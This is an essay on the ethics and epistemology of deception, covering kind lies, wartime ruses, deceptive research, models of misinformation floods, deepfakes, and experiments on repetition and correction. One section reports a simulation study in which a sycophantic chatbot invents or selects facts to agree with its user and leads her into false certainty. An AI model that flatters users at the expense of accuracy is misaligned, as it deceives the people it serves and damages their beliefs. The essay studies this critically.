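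Several critics asked why someone who has broken his own duties to others should still have this protection. Shiffrin answers that truthfulness isn't a resource to withhold from people who don't cooperate, and that wrongdoers usually need relationships of trust to reform. This seems too strict if only an elaborate story would save the friend. Simpson's objection that people can rebuild relations with someone who tricked them is persuasive in such a case, but it assumes that the murderer can later recognise when someone is being honest with him. He can still do that if the householder has only told him that the friend ran off towards the river, but not if the householder has taught him that every witness lies and that his own eyes are unreliable.

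Timmermann retells a children's story from 1792 in which a captain bursts into a house with his sword, looking for a servant he thinks has stolen his dog. The innocent servant is hiding in a locked wardrobe. The householder convinces the captain that the servant is not a thief, and captain and servant are reunited. If the captain had distrusted all evidence, he might have been just as harmless that day, but nobody could have convinced him of the servant's innocence.

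### War and play

Xenophon thought that a general who deceives the enemy acts justly. Soldiers expect tricks, and a trick may kill fewer people than an assault. Dummy tanks give the enemy a false belief about where the attack will come, and the attack corrects it. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions permits camouflage and decoys but forbids soldiers to kill or capture enemies by pretending to surrender. A soldier who shoots from under a white flag gives his enemies a reason to ignore the next white flag, which may be genuine. If they do ignore it, they have lost the trust that Shiffrin thinks opponents need to end a conflict without force.

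Deception in play may be permitted because the people deceived have consented to it. Cohen and Zultan (2021), in *The Deceiving Game*, mention an analysis on which actors can't deceive an audience, because nobody takes their lines as a guarantee of truth. That analysis fits theatre better than poker or magic, since a bluff can make the other player believe something false about the cards, and a conjuror's audience may think the coin is in his left hand. The player and the audience have agreed to be fooled about the cards or the coin until the game ends. A conjuror who convinces a widow that he speaks to her husband has gone beyond that agreement, because she may go on consulting mediums for years.

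### Kind lies

In *Community standards of deception* (2022), the psychologist Emma Levine found that people think lying is ethical when it prevents what she calls "unnecessary harm", where the truth would hurt and the listener couldn't learn or gain anything from it. One participant, quoted by Chicago Booth, the business school where Levine works, said that if a careless driver killed a beloved dog, they would rather hear that it had died in its sleep.

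This defence counts against any well-meant lie that damages the listener's ability to learn. Suppose a man comforts a novelist after a bad review by telling her that all critics are jealous of her. He only wants to get her through the evening, but she will also dismiss the next review, which might have helped her improve her book. Falsely saying that he loved the novel would have been a plainer lie, but it would have harmed her less.

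### Research that deceives its subjects

Psychologists sometimes hide the real purpose of an experiment because people behave differently when they know it. According to *Bending Our Ethics Code*, psychologists agree at least that deception should be a last resort. *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research* suggests that researchers might prefer an honest study even if somewhat less effective. Ethics codes also require debriefing, in which researchers reveal the deception afterwards and let participants withdraw their data.

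Debriefing sometimes fails for practical reasons. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* points out that online participants can close the browser halfway through and miss the debriefing. The problem would be worse if the experiment damaged people's ability to correct their beliefs. Debriefing is testimony, so it can repair a false belief only while the participant still trusts the people who debrief her. If researchers convinced a student that scientists routinely lie, she would have reason to doubt these scientists too when they told her that the claim was false.

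Small deceptions may also add up to this kind of damage. Charness and colleagues report in *What is considered deception in experimental economics?* that the journal *Experimental Economics* doesn't consider studies that deceive participants. Economists commonly defend such bans by arguing that people deceived by one experimenter won't believe the next one's instructions. But the bans can reassure participants only if they know about them, and a survey described in the USC Schaeffer Center's *To deceive or not to deceive* found that students were largely unaware of them. Shiffrin's objection to deceptive research doesn't depend on such effects. According to Simpson, she thinks it conflicts with the university's role as a place that values knowledge for its own sake.

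### Narrow, temporary and reversible

These cases suggest that a deception can be justified only if it is narrow (it concerns one subject), temporary (the false belief soon lapses) and reversible (ordinary evidence can correct it). The lie to the murderer, the dummy tanks and the bluff at poker meet all three conditions, while Victor's treatment of Ruth meets none. Meeting them isn't enough to justify a deception, since Tom's lie about the electricity bill met all three and he still wronged Anna.

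Some defensible lies fail the test. Suppose a dying woman asks whether her son survived the crash that injured her, and a nurse falsely says that he did. Lying to people near death is one of the eight kinds of deception that most of Levine's participants accepted. The woman will never learn the truth, but the lie leaves her as able as before to weigh what people tell her. So it would be better to apply the test to her ability to correct her beliefs rather than to each false belief.

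Wartime disinformation is harder to judge. Suppose an army imitates the enemy's civilian radio station and announces that a bridge has collapsed, so that enemy tanks will take a longer road. The lie concerns one bridge and will be out of date in two days. But farmers hear it too. Some drive to the bridge, find it standing and stop believing the station, so they don't believe the real station's accurate warning of an air raid a week later. The commander's deception of the tank crews is narrow, but it also damages the farmers' main source of news. Because the farmers aren't fighting, he needs a much stronger reason for harming them, and he can't apply the rule properly without considering everyone who will hear the broadcast.

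A correction may also come too late to restore trust. In the Hidden Brain podcast interview *When It's Okay to Lie*, Levine discusses the American health authorities' early advice on COVID. They were not recommending masks for the general public in March 2020, but by April they were. She says officials feared a shortage would leave health workers without masks, and that their lack of openness did lasting damage to trust in public health. She gives no measurements, and people had many other reasons to lose trust during the pandemic. If she is right, though, the damage lasted even though officials misled people about only one subject and corrected it within weeks. Levine thinks they could have said from the start that masks were essential and asked people to leave the best ones for health workers.

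In an emergency, however, the rule looks too strict. Many people who would lie to the murderer would also kill him if nothing else could save the friend, and killing is irreversible. If the householder may kill the murderer, it is hard to see why he may not ruin the man's judgment instead, if he can and has no milder choice. So the rule can't be absolute. More plausibly, damaging someone's ability to correct his beliefs needs the sort of justification that a serious bodily injury needs, such as a grave threat from that person that nothing gentler would stop. Such cases must be very rare. Victor needed a year to do what he did to Ruth, but a householder facing a drawn sword has a few seconds, and an ordinary lie is far more useful to him.

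### How people judge deception

Arguments about deception often appeal to what most people think, and psychologists have tested some of these claims. In one of Levine's studies, described by Chicago Booth, a manager has a list of employees who will lose their jobs within a month. On a Friday afternoon, an employee on the list asks the manager for news. Just under 23% of participants thought it was acceptable for the manager to lie, compared with 52% when the employee was getting married the next day. In another study, Levine asked participants to imagine being the liar, the person deceived or an outside judge. Most people in each position accepted deception when the truth would do a lot of immediate harm and have little long-term value.

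People may think better of kind liars than of honest speakers. In *Are liars ethical?*, Levine and Schweitzer (2014) found that participants judged people who lied to benefit others more moral than people who told the truth. Science in Poland's *We value honesty but consider 'prosocial liars' more moral, study finds* describes a study in which nearly 900 Americans read about people evaluating the failed dishes of two cooks, only one of whom welcomed criticism. Participants again tended to see evaluators who were untruthful to spare feelings as more moral.

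But deceivers and the people they deceive don't always agree. Levine reports that doctors and patients both think honesty is the most ethical way to handle a bad but uncertain prognosis. If the doctor isn't going to be honest, though, patients prefer false hope to silence, while doctors prefer silence.

Many philosophers think lying is worse than misleading someone with a true statement. Wiegmann, in *Is lying morally different from misleading?*, gave 761 participants ten matched pairs of cases. In one, Dennis wants to keep an annoying friend away from a party, so he either lies that he isn't going or tells her, truthfully, that he has to work. Participants generally judged the two kinds of deception equally wrong and equally bad for future trust. When asked which they would choose if they had to deceive someone, a clear majority preferred misleading.

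Cohen and Zultan ran a game for money. A "consultant" sees three balls from an urn, and an "investor" decides how much of 100 points to risk. The investment pays off only if the urn holds mostly blue balls, but the consultant earns whatever the investor puts in, so she gains by suggesting she saw mostly blue. Some consultants could do this only by lying ("I saw two blue balls"), others only by saying something true but misleading ("I saw blue"), and others only by placing a small bet that the investor would see. Among 139 economics students, after seeing mostly orange, 65% of those who could lie did so, compared with 51% of those who could mislead with a truth and 57% of those who could place the bet. These differences could easily be due to chance. Investors trusted the three signals about equally, and a second experiment with 168 people gave similar results.

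Repetition affects moral judgments too. In *Misinformation and Morality*, Effron and Raj (2020) showed 138 Americans six fake political headlines, four times each. The participants then judged these headlines and six new ones, after reading that fact-checkers had found all twelve false. On a scale from 0 to 100, their condemnation of publishing the headlines averaged 66.4 for the familiar ones and 70.4 for the new ones. They didn't believe the familiar headlines any more than the new ones, but they were slightly more willing to share them. Across four experiments and a pilot, with 2,587 people in all, Effron and Raj found that even one earlier viewing could soften condemnation. The four-point difference is small and doesn't show how long the effect lasts, but it suggests that someone who repeats a falsehood often enough may meet less disapproval, even from people who know it is false.

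### What these studies can show about right and wrong

Surveys can't settle whether a deception is permissible, because a majority can be wrong about morality. But they can show how people would want to be treated, which matters when a moral argument depends on consent. Levine's results help to answer Bok's complaint that liars forget the deceived person's point of view. They don't show whether a particular listener would agree to be deceived, and the doctors' mistake about their patients suggests that liars are poor at guessing this.

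Experiments can also test factual claims within a moral argument. Some philosophers hold that lying is worse than other deception because it betrays more trust. Cohen and Zultan reply that people in their game trusted possible lies no more than other signals, so a liar had no more trust to betray. This is fair evidence against that argument, but investors in the game knew that the consultant profited from their investment. A wife may trust her husband's plain statement in a way that nobody trusts a stranger's message in a game. The result also doesn't affect Shiffrin's case against lying, which doesn't depend on how much people trust each other.

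The repetition effect is a reason to be cautious about moral surveys in general. Publishing a false headline doesn't become more acceptable because the reader has seen it before, so something irrelevant influenced at least some of those judgments. People may also praise a moral stance they don't share. Levine describes a study in which each participant judged one of two people who told the same lie. One had said that lying is always wrong, the other that it is sometimes wrong. The first person received higher moral ratings on average, even from participants who believed that lying is sometimes ethical.

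People can judge a lie immoral without wanting the law to act against it. Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska, in *Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, asked 832 German students and 885 people from Germany, Italy and the United States about lies in contract negotiations. Participants were generally more likely to call a lie immoral than to think it should allow the deceived party to cancel the contract.

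None of these studies compares a single lie with lasting damage to someone's ability to correct her beliefs. A researcher could test this by asking participants to judge both the story of Tom and Anna and the lucky version of Victor and Ruth. If participants still judged Victor more harshly, they would be objecting to something other than practical harm.

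## Formal models of a reasoner given false inputs

Researchers use mathematical models and computer simulations to study what it takes to damage someone's ability to correct her beliefs, which surveys about deceivers can't show. Victor and Gregory both gave their victims false beliefs about whom to trust. A deceiver might need less than that if he could disable even a perfect reasoner just by controlling the messages that reach her. In many of the models, the reasoner never forgets anything and always updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, so if bad inputs defeat her, better reasoning won't protect anyone else from them.

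### The arithmetic of a flood

Suppose a woman wants to know whether a claim is true and starts at even odds. Honest reports are right 90% of the time, so one that affirms the claim has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises her probability to 90%. Then someone floods her with fabricated messages that look exactly like honest reports. The fabrications affirm or deny the claim at random, and they make up nine in ten of the messages she receives.

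If the claim is true, honest messages affirming it make up 9% of all messages and fabrications affirming it make up 45%, so 54% of messages affirm it. If the claim is false, the shares are 1% and 45%, so 46% affirm it. A message affirming the claim therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17.

To reach 90% she now needs 14 more messages on one side than on the other. The true side's lead grows by an average of 8 messages for every 100 she reads, so this takes about 175 messages. If she could tell honest reports from fabrications, she would read ten messages on average to find an honest one, ten times as many as she would without the fabrications. The rest of the increase, from ten messages to about 175, occurs because the fabrications resemble honest reports.

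A reader who knows about the flood is 54% confident after the first message and right 54% of the time, so she stays calibrated but learns very little. A reader who doesn't know about it gives every message a likelihood ratio of 9, so after one message she is 90% confident but wrong 46% of the time. After eleven messages she is still at least 90% confident in one answer, and that answer is wrong 39% of the time. After 101 messages, it is wrong 21% of the time. She could discover the flood by noticing that her sources contradict each other far more often than honest ones would, but that would only put her in the first reader's position.

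Contradictory fabrications work better against an informed reader than a consistent story does. If every fabrication affirmed the claim, a denial could come only from an honest source, so the fabrications would not weaken it as evidence. The reader would expect about one denial in a hundred messages if the claim were true and about nine if it were false, so she could soon tell which it was.

### A flood that fools nobody

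Flooding can work even when everyone recognises the irrelevant messages. In *Flooding the Zone*, Hahn, Assaad and Schöppl (2025) simulated ten agents trying to find out whether a claim is true. The agents form a ring, and each has four neighbours. Ten pieces of real evidence, some stronger than others, start out scattered among them. At every step, each agent picks one of its items at random and passes it to its neighbours. The agents update by Bayes's rule and know exactly how strong each item is as evidence. The flood adds up to 90 irrelevant items.

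The time it took for every agent to receive all ten pieces of evidence rose linearly with the number of irrelevant items. Flooding the network had the same effect as making the agents speak less often. When Hahn and colleagues stopped the simulation after 50 steps, as an election might stop a debate, the agents in flooded networks had less accurate beliefs and disagreed more. Adding connections between agents spread the evidence faster, but in larger networks of up to 50 agents each irrelevant item caused more delay.

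This flood only delays the discovery of the truth, so it does lasting harm only if there is a deadline or people lose interest. The agents also add to the flood by passing on messages that a sensible person wouldn't share if she knew they were irrelevant. Hahn and colleagues accept that selective sharing would reduce the effect but doubt it would remove it. An agent can select only from the evidence it has, and earlier simulations found that sharing only the best of that evidence can itself make a group less accurate and more polarised. The model gives its agents one unrealistic advantage, because they take in everything they receive instantly, while a person needs time to read it.

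### Knowing that some sources are unreliable

The reader who knew about the flood had higher-order evidence, since she knew what share of the messages were fabricated, though not which ones. *Misinformation and higher-order evidence* (Ball, Koliousis and colleagues, 2024) tests how much such knowledge helps a whole community. In one illustration, doctors choose between an old drug that cures half of all patients and a new one that cures slightly more, though for all the doctors know it might cure slightly fewer. Each doctor prescribes the new drug only while she thinks it is probably better, and tells the others how her patients did.

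In the simulations, 64 agents all communicated with one another, and the new option succeeded 50.1% of the time. Some agents were unreliable and either made up their results at random or reported the reverse of what had happened. Everyone knew how many agents were unreliable but not which ones. In some communities the agents trusted every report anyway, and in others they discounted each report according to the share of unreliable agents. Ball and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each combination. The table gives the results when about three quarters of the agents were unreliable.

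| Unreliable agents | How the others treat reports | Correct verdicts, among communities that reached one | Median steps to a correct verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Trust them all | 97.8% | 321 |
| Report at random | Trust them all | 70.0% | 847 |
| Report at random | Discount them | 96.9% | 1,315 |
| Report the reverse | Trust them all | 1.8% | 459 (nine communities) |
| Report the reverse | Discount them | 93.8% | 1,238 |

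Even without unreliable agents, 11 of the 500 communities rejected the better drug. A run of unlucky results can persuade every doctor that the new drug is worse. They all stop prescribing it, so no new evidence arrives to correct the mistake. Enough liars in a trusting community make this the normal outcome. A deceiver who gets people to stop investigating therefore doesn't need to keep lying to them.

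Ball and colleagues conclude that discounting makes a community more accurate but usually slower. The table fits this conclusion better than their other figures do. When a quarter of the agents reported the reverse of their results, communities that discounted reached the truth in a median of 415 steps, compared with 610 for those that trusted everyone. When half the agents lied, the medians were 633 and 1,118. So against liars, discounting was often both faster and more accurate. It is still only a rule of thumb, because an ideal reasoner who knew that three quarters of her colleagues reversed their results could treat the average report as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

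A few unreliable people can slow a community's learning substantially if they are well connected. Ball and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of 1,005 people who had exchanged emails at a European research institution. When the ten best-connected members reported the reverse of their results, a trusting community took a median of 2,000 steps to reach an average confidence of 70% in the truth, up from 1,250. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten simulations of each kind.

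### Campaigners who never change their minds

Douven and Hegselmann (2021), in *Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model*, studied agents who estimate a number between 0 and 1. At each step an agent averages the estimates of everyone whose opinion is close enough to her own, then moves part of the way towards the truth, which stands for evidence from the world:

new estimate = (1 − α) × average of nearby estimates + α × truth

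Here α is the weight she gives to evidence from the world. Truth-seekers follow this rule, while "campaigners" repeat one false number forever. "Free riders" average other people's opinions but never use evidence from the world.

Douven and Hegselmann distinguish misinformation campaigns, which try to convert people to the campaigner's opinion, from disinformation campaigns, which try only to divert people from the truth. Most people don't use the words this way. In the model, campaigners often diverted truth-seekers who gave a fair amount of weight to evidence from the world, but almost never converted them.

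Small lies diverted them best. In one set of simulations the truth was 0.1, and 50 truth-seekers listened to anyone within 0.2 of their own opinion and gave the world half the weight. Their total squared error over 50 steps averaged 15.8 when there were no campaigners. With 25 campaigners repeating 0.3 it rose to 21.5, but with campaigners repeating 0.5 or 0.7 it hardly changed. The formula shows why. Once the truth-seekers agree on an estimate x, it stops moving when

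x = 0.5 × (50x + 25 × 0.3)/75 + 0.5 × 0.1

which gives x = 0.15. They are stuck half as high again as the truth, because 0.3 is near enough for them to keep listening. They soon stop listening to anyone who says 0.7.

Free riders can help campaigners spread a lie that is too far from the truth to influence truth-seekers directly. They settle between the two groups, close enough for both to influence them, and their opinions then influence the truth-seekers. In many settings, ten free riders were almost as effective as fifty at keeping truth-seekers from the exact truth, though more free riders could pull the truth-seekers further from it.

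Douven and Hegselmann also tried a defence in which agents copy how open-minded their neighbours are. Since campaigners listen to nobody, agents near them become less open-minded. The defence raised the share of truth-seekers who got the right answer from almost none to nearly all when the lie was 0.1 away from the truth, but made things slightly worse when it was 0.25 away. They found no single policy that works in every case.

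The agents in this model are far from perfect reasoners. A careful person would notice that the campaigners never change their minds and disregard them. So we learn more from the model about people who judge sources by how reasonable they sound than about the limits of rationality.

### Fakes and the information a video carries

Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021) that deepfakes reduce the information videos carry. Deepfakes are realistic videos, made with machine learning, that tend to show people doing or saying things they never did. *Real Fakes* (Harris 2022) explains the argument through Fallis's comparison with snakes. The colouring of the venomous coral snake warns predators away, but some harmless king snakes look much the same. The more of these king snakes there are, the lower the likelihood ratio of the colouring, and the less information it carries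 about whether a snake is venomous.

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 1% chance that a politician took a bribe. If he did, there is a 20% chance that a video of it will appear. If he didn't, there is a 0.02% chance that someone will produce a convincing fake. Such a video is therefore 1,000 times as likely to appear if he took the bribe as if he didn't, so seeing one raises her confidence from 1% to 91%. If fakes become a hundred times as common, that ratio falls to 10, and the same video raises her confidence only to 9%. Even if the video is genuine and she reasons correctly, it now gives her much weaker evidence.

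Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, replies that deepfakes may make false positives more likely and still pose a negligible threat. The example shows how Fallis and Atencia-Linares could both be right. If fakes became only 50% more common, the ratio would fall to 667 and the video would still raise her confidence to 87%. Fallis's argument establishes that the ratio falls, but estimating how far requires evidence about how often convincing fakes appear.

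Harris goes further, arguing that fakes can threaten knowledge merely by being likely to exist. If so, someone may fail to learn from a genuine video even where nobody has made a fake yet. Harris also describes Regina Rini's point that deepfakes make lying easier, because a politician can dismiss genuine footage as fake.

### A chatbot that agrees with its user

A sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that tends to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, adjusts its falsehoods to what she already thinks. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations between such a chatbot and a user who updates perfectly. Each conversation concerns one question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and lasts 100 rounds. The user starts at even odds. A round goes like this:

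1. The user voices one of the two answers. The more confident she is in an answer, the more likely she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. In an impartial reply it picks at random and reports truthfully. In a sycophantic reply it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, inventing the fact if necessary.
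4. The user updates by Bayes's rule.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies, ran 10,000 conversations at each setting, and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. At first they had her assume that every reply was impartial. When this was true, she almost never became that confident. The rate rose with the share of sycophantic replies and was already clearly higher at 10%. When every reply was sycophantic, the rate reached 50%, because her first remark then determined what she would come to believe.

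Each fact has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the reasoner becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once she has heard twelve more facts for it than against it. Once she leans towards the falsehood, she voices it more often and then hears more support for it. A chatbot that invented facts at random misled her less often than one that invented facts to please her.

Forbidding the chatbot to say anything false helped but didn't solve the problem. Suppose vaccines are safe and the user says they are dangerous. Each of the two facts has a 40% chance of counting against vaccines, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does. A sycophantic chatbot reports one that does, so 64% of such replies give the user true evidence for a false conclusion, even though most of the facts support vaccine safety.

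Warning the user also helped. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and works out how sycophantic it is as they talk. She became certain of something false much less often than an unwarned user, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, it still happened more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, she noticed the flattery, discounted the replies and tended to stay about 50% confident, like the reader who knows about the flood. A chatbot restricted to true statements was more dangerous to her than one that made things up, probably because its flattery was harder to detect.

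Chandra and colleagues compare this with Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Without further evidence, she convicts nobody. The prosecutor chooses a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the test works, yet she convicts all 60 flagged defendants, because half of them are guilty.

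If someone has judged a source's reliability correctly, there is a limit to how often it can make her certain of a falsehood. Suppose a claim is true and a source is right 90% of the time. Its report divides her odds against the claim by 9 nine times in ten, and multiplies them by 9 one time in ten. On average, the odds are multiplied by 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1, so the average doesn't change. The same is true of any source whose reliability she has judged correctly. If she starts at 1:1, she can't reach 99:1 against the truth in more than one case in 99, because the average odds would then exceed 1. The warned user starts out thinking every degree of sycophancy is equally likely, so for her the limit applies to the average over all degrees, and she may do worse at some.

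So the 50% failure rate depends on the user's false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. A deceiver can keep a perfect reasoner ignorant for as long as he controls her inputs. But he can make her certain of falsehoods more than occasionally only if she is also wrong about her sources, as Ruth was.

### Polluted environments and the victim's fault

In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy (2022) describes a visitor who gets lost in a foreign city because pranksters have tampered with the tourist office's map. If he had no reason to suspect tampering, he used the map as he should have, and the fault lies in the map. Levy thinks most people who reject well-established science are in a similar position. They rely on others, as everyone must, but their sources are bad.

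Levy calls an environment "epistemically polluted" when the signs people use to recognise experts no longer reliably indicate expertise. These signs include qualifications, peer-reviewed publications, a record of correct predictions and agreement among specialists. He describes how drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Until the journals were exposed as fake, they made the companies' claims more credible. Their exposure gave people a reason to trust real journals less, much as king snakes that mimic coral snakes make the coral snake's warning less reliable.

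A propagandist can mislead people without faking any evidence. Levy cites a model by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall in which propagandists promote only sound studies, but choose the ones that happened to give misleading results. Policymakers grow more confident of a falsehood while the scientists converge on the truth, even if the policymakers also hear from the scientists directly. Small studies are the most useful for this because they give misleading results more often. Suppose a treatment works for 60% of patients. A study of ten patients has a 17% chance of finding that it worked for fewer than half, while a study of a hundred has less than a 2% chance. Dividing a thousand patients into a hundred small studies would therefore produce about 17 misleading results on average, while ten large studies would probably produce none.

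If perfect reasoners can go wrong like this, a person's false belief doesn't show that she reasoned badly or is to blame. This supports the earlier judgment that Victor wronged Ruth, even though she drew her own conclusions. But the models alone don't establish Levy's claim that most bad beliefs arise this way. They show only that a rational person could end up with such a belief, and a lazy or biased person could end up with the same one.

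Even if the victim isn't to blame, it doesn't follow that someone else is. Hahn and colleagues point out that many well-meaning people passing on poor information could produce the same flood as a hostile government. Douven and Hegselmann blame free riders for relying on other people's research, but these free riders don't mean to help the campaigners either.

### Leaving, checking and ignoring

Most of these models leave out obvious ways to escape false inputs. Real people can ignore a bad source, check its claims or stop using it, but the user in Chandra and colleagues' model has only one source and never closes the chat to ask a doctor.

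Douven and Hegselmann point out that campaigners can't influence an agent who relies only on her own observations, but she also gives up learning from other people, which they think nobody could do without. The philosopher Sven Bernecker proposes the milder approach of cutting down on news and avoiding certain sources and topics. Harris replies that a person who avoids fakes by forming fewer beliefs also ends up knowing less. In the flood, a woman who ignores every message stays at 50%, which may be what the flooder wants.

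Checking is a much better response. One report that the flooded reader knows is honest gives her almost as much evidence as a surplus of 14 unsorted messages. If a chatbot has made a user 99% sure of a falsehood, three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of the truth, are enough to bring her to 88% confidence in the truth. So the damage in these models lasts only if something keeps the person from consulting such sources or giving them due weight. A warning that discredits the sources in advance would have this effect, and so would a lack of time. Harris notes that even people who know how to tell real science from fake may find it too much work.

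Levy expects his readers to believe that they could sort lies from truth. He agrees that they would probably do better than most people, but mainly because they have learned which institutions to trust. As a counterexample to their confidence, he cites Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science who later co-wrote a well-known book about manufactured doubt. In the early 1990s she taught students "both sides" of a supposed debate about acid rain, using the arguments of a scientist whose claims other researchers had already refuted. Those arguments had reached the public through magazines and television. Checking didn't protect her, because the sources a careful person would consult had repeated the same error.

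The user who assumes her chatbot is impartial has no reason to leave it, and some real users have kept using a chatbot after suspecting that it flattered them. The warned user has the strongest reason to leave a chatbot that flatters her constantly, since she soon notices that its answers give her no information. She is more likely to stay with one that flatters her a third of the time, which was the more dangerous of the two in the simulations.

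## Experiments on repetition, correction and general distrust

The simulated user of a flattering chatbot updated her beliefs perfectly, which real people don't do. To study how real people respond to falsehoods, psychologists show them headlines, trivia or short stories, usually for a few minutes, and ask what they believe. Some recent trials use AI systems as the persuaders, but most of this research doesn't. Falsehoods clearly affect people in these experiments, but it is harder to tell whether they only plant false beliefs or also make people worse at distinguishing true from false.

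### Discernment and response bias

Suppose a woman reads 100 true headlines and 100 false ones, and believes 70 of the true ones and 30 of the false ones. The gap of 40 percentage points is her discernment. Response bias is her general tendency to believe or disbelieve whatever she reads. If the share of true headlines she believes fell from 70% to 50%, the cause could be a change in her discernment or in her response bias.

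| | True headlines she believes | False headlines she believes | Discernment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| If she becomes suspicious of all news | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| If she can no longer tell true from false | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

A participant who has only become suspicious still separates true headlines from false ones as well as before, while one who is guessing has lost that ability. A researcher who showed participants only true headlines could find that both accepted half of them, and couldn't tell suspicion from guessing. A researcher who showed only false headlines might think he had improved participants' judgment when he had only made them suspicious.

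*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* makes the same distinction using signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell signal from noise. A person with low "truth sensitivity" has trouble telling true from false, while one with a low "acceptance threshold" believes things too easily. Discernment, calculated by subtracting one percentage from the other, measures sensitivity only roughly, because somebody who believes nothing scores zero even if she could sort the headlines well when pressed. It is still a much better measure of damage than a fall in trust, though it measures only how well a person judges now, not how readily she would correct a mistake.

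### Repetition

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later rate the truth of a second list that mixes those statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for the inflated results of small studies, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) and when more than a week passed between the two lists (0.25).

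*Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites experiments in which repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted what participants already knew, and after delays of up to a month. It also cites cases where this happened with highly implausible statements, though Ye and colleagues think the effect is unreliable for such statements. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that even people who accept climate science find climate-sceptical claims more believable after hearing them again. The paper's explanation is that people process a repeated claim more easily and take the ease as a sign of truth. Ease can be a reasonable sign, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one.

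Repetition makes true statements more believable too. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. So if a person hears true and false claims repeated equally often, she becomes more inclined to judge those claims true but stays about as good at telling which are true. A propagandist who repeats only falsehoods plants false beliefs, but these experiments provide no evidence that he makes his audience worse at judging claims he never mentioned.

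People can resist the effect of repetition on belief. When participants judged whether each statement was true on first reading it, the effect fell to 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. When they learned early on that a statement was false, the effect reversed, and they later rated it as less true than a new one. Feedback seemed to work best and simple "false" labels hardly at all, though few studies have compared them. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

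### Corrections that only partly work

In a well-known experiment by Johnson and Seifert, participants read a story about a warehouse fire as a series of short reports. An early report suggested that someone had carelessly stored flammable liquids in a closet, and a later one retracted this. When the researchers then asked what could have caused the explosions, people still tended to mention the liquids, a result known as the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that the effect occurs even in people who demonstrably remember the correction, and in people warned about the effect beforehand.

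Some of this could be ordinary updating, because a reader who trusts the correction less than the original report may reasonably still think the liquids were probably there. But that doesn't explain why someone who accepts the correction would still bring up the liquids. Perhaps she does so because the correction leaves the explosions unexplained.

*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of corrections?* describes two ways to judge whether a correction worked. Its readers can be compared with people who read no correction, or with people who never saw the falsehood. They usually rely on the falsehood less than the first group, but often more than the second. Suppose 80% of readers mention the falsehood without a correction, 40% after one, and 10% if the story never included it. The correction has halved the number of readers who mention the falsehood, but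 that number is still four times what it would have been if the story had left it out.

This may be one reason why researchers disagree about how well corrections work. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their meta-analysis, which found that attempts to debunk false claims about science did little on average. The estimate from 75 studies was 0.11 standard deviations, consistent with no effect. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute that result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, points out that the pessimistic conclusion rests mainly on one overall average for "debunking", although the paper also reports a separate average for corrections. Since Chan and Albarracin combined several kinds of study, including work on continued influence, it is hard to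 say what the overall average measures.

Continued influence also has limits. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which participants read an accusation against a person and then a retraction. The accusation strongly affected their impressions at first. After the retraction, a small effect remained in one experiment and none in the other two.

Continued influence comes closer than repetition to showing a fault in how people correct their beliefs. But it appears in ordinary participants even when nobody has attacked their trust in others or themselves, so it seems to be a normal weakness that a deceiver can exploit. There is no evidence that the warehouse story made anyone worse at correcting other beliefs.

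### Distrust that spreads to true news

*Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) came close to testing whether flooding people with falsehoods makes them worse at telling true from false. In two experiments, 2,735 Americans rated the accuracy of headlines, and the share of false headlines they saw ranged from 17% to 83%. Participants who saw more false headlines trusted the news less, but they didn't rate the headlines as any less accurate, and they told true from false as well as the other participants did.

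A flood destroys discernment when the fabrications look exactly like honest reports. Here people could see differences, so each true headline was still good evidence. But participants who saw more false news overestimated their own discernment by more, and this loss of calibration could make people less willing to check what they read. However, *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* distinguishes confidence in one's general ability from confidence in a particular judgment, and reports that people are right more often about the items they feel sure of. So a person who overrates her own judgment may still know which headlines she ought to look up.

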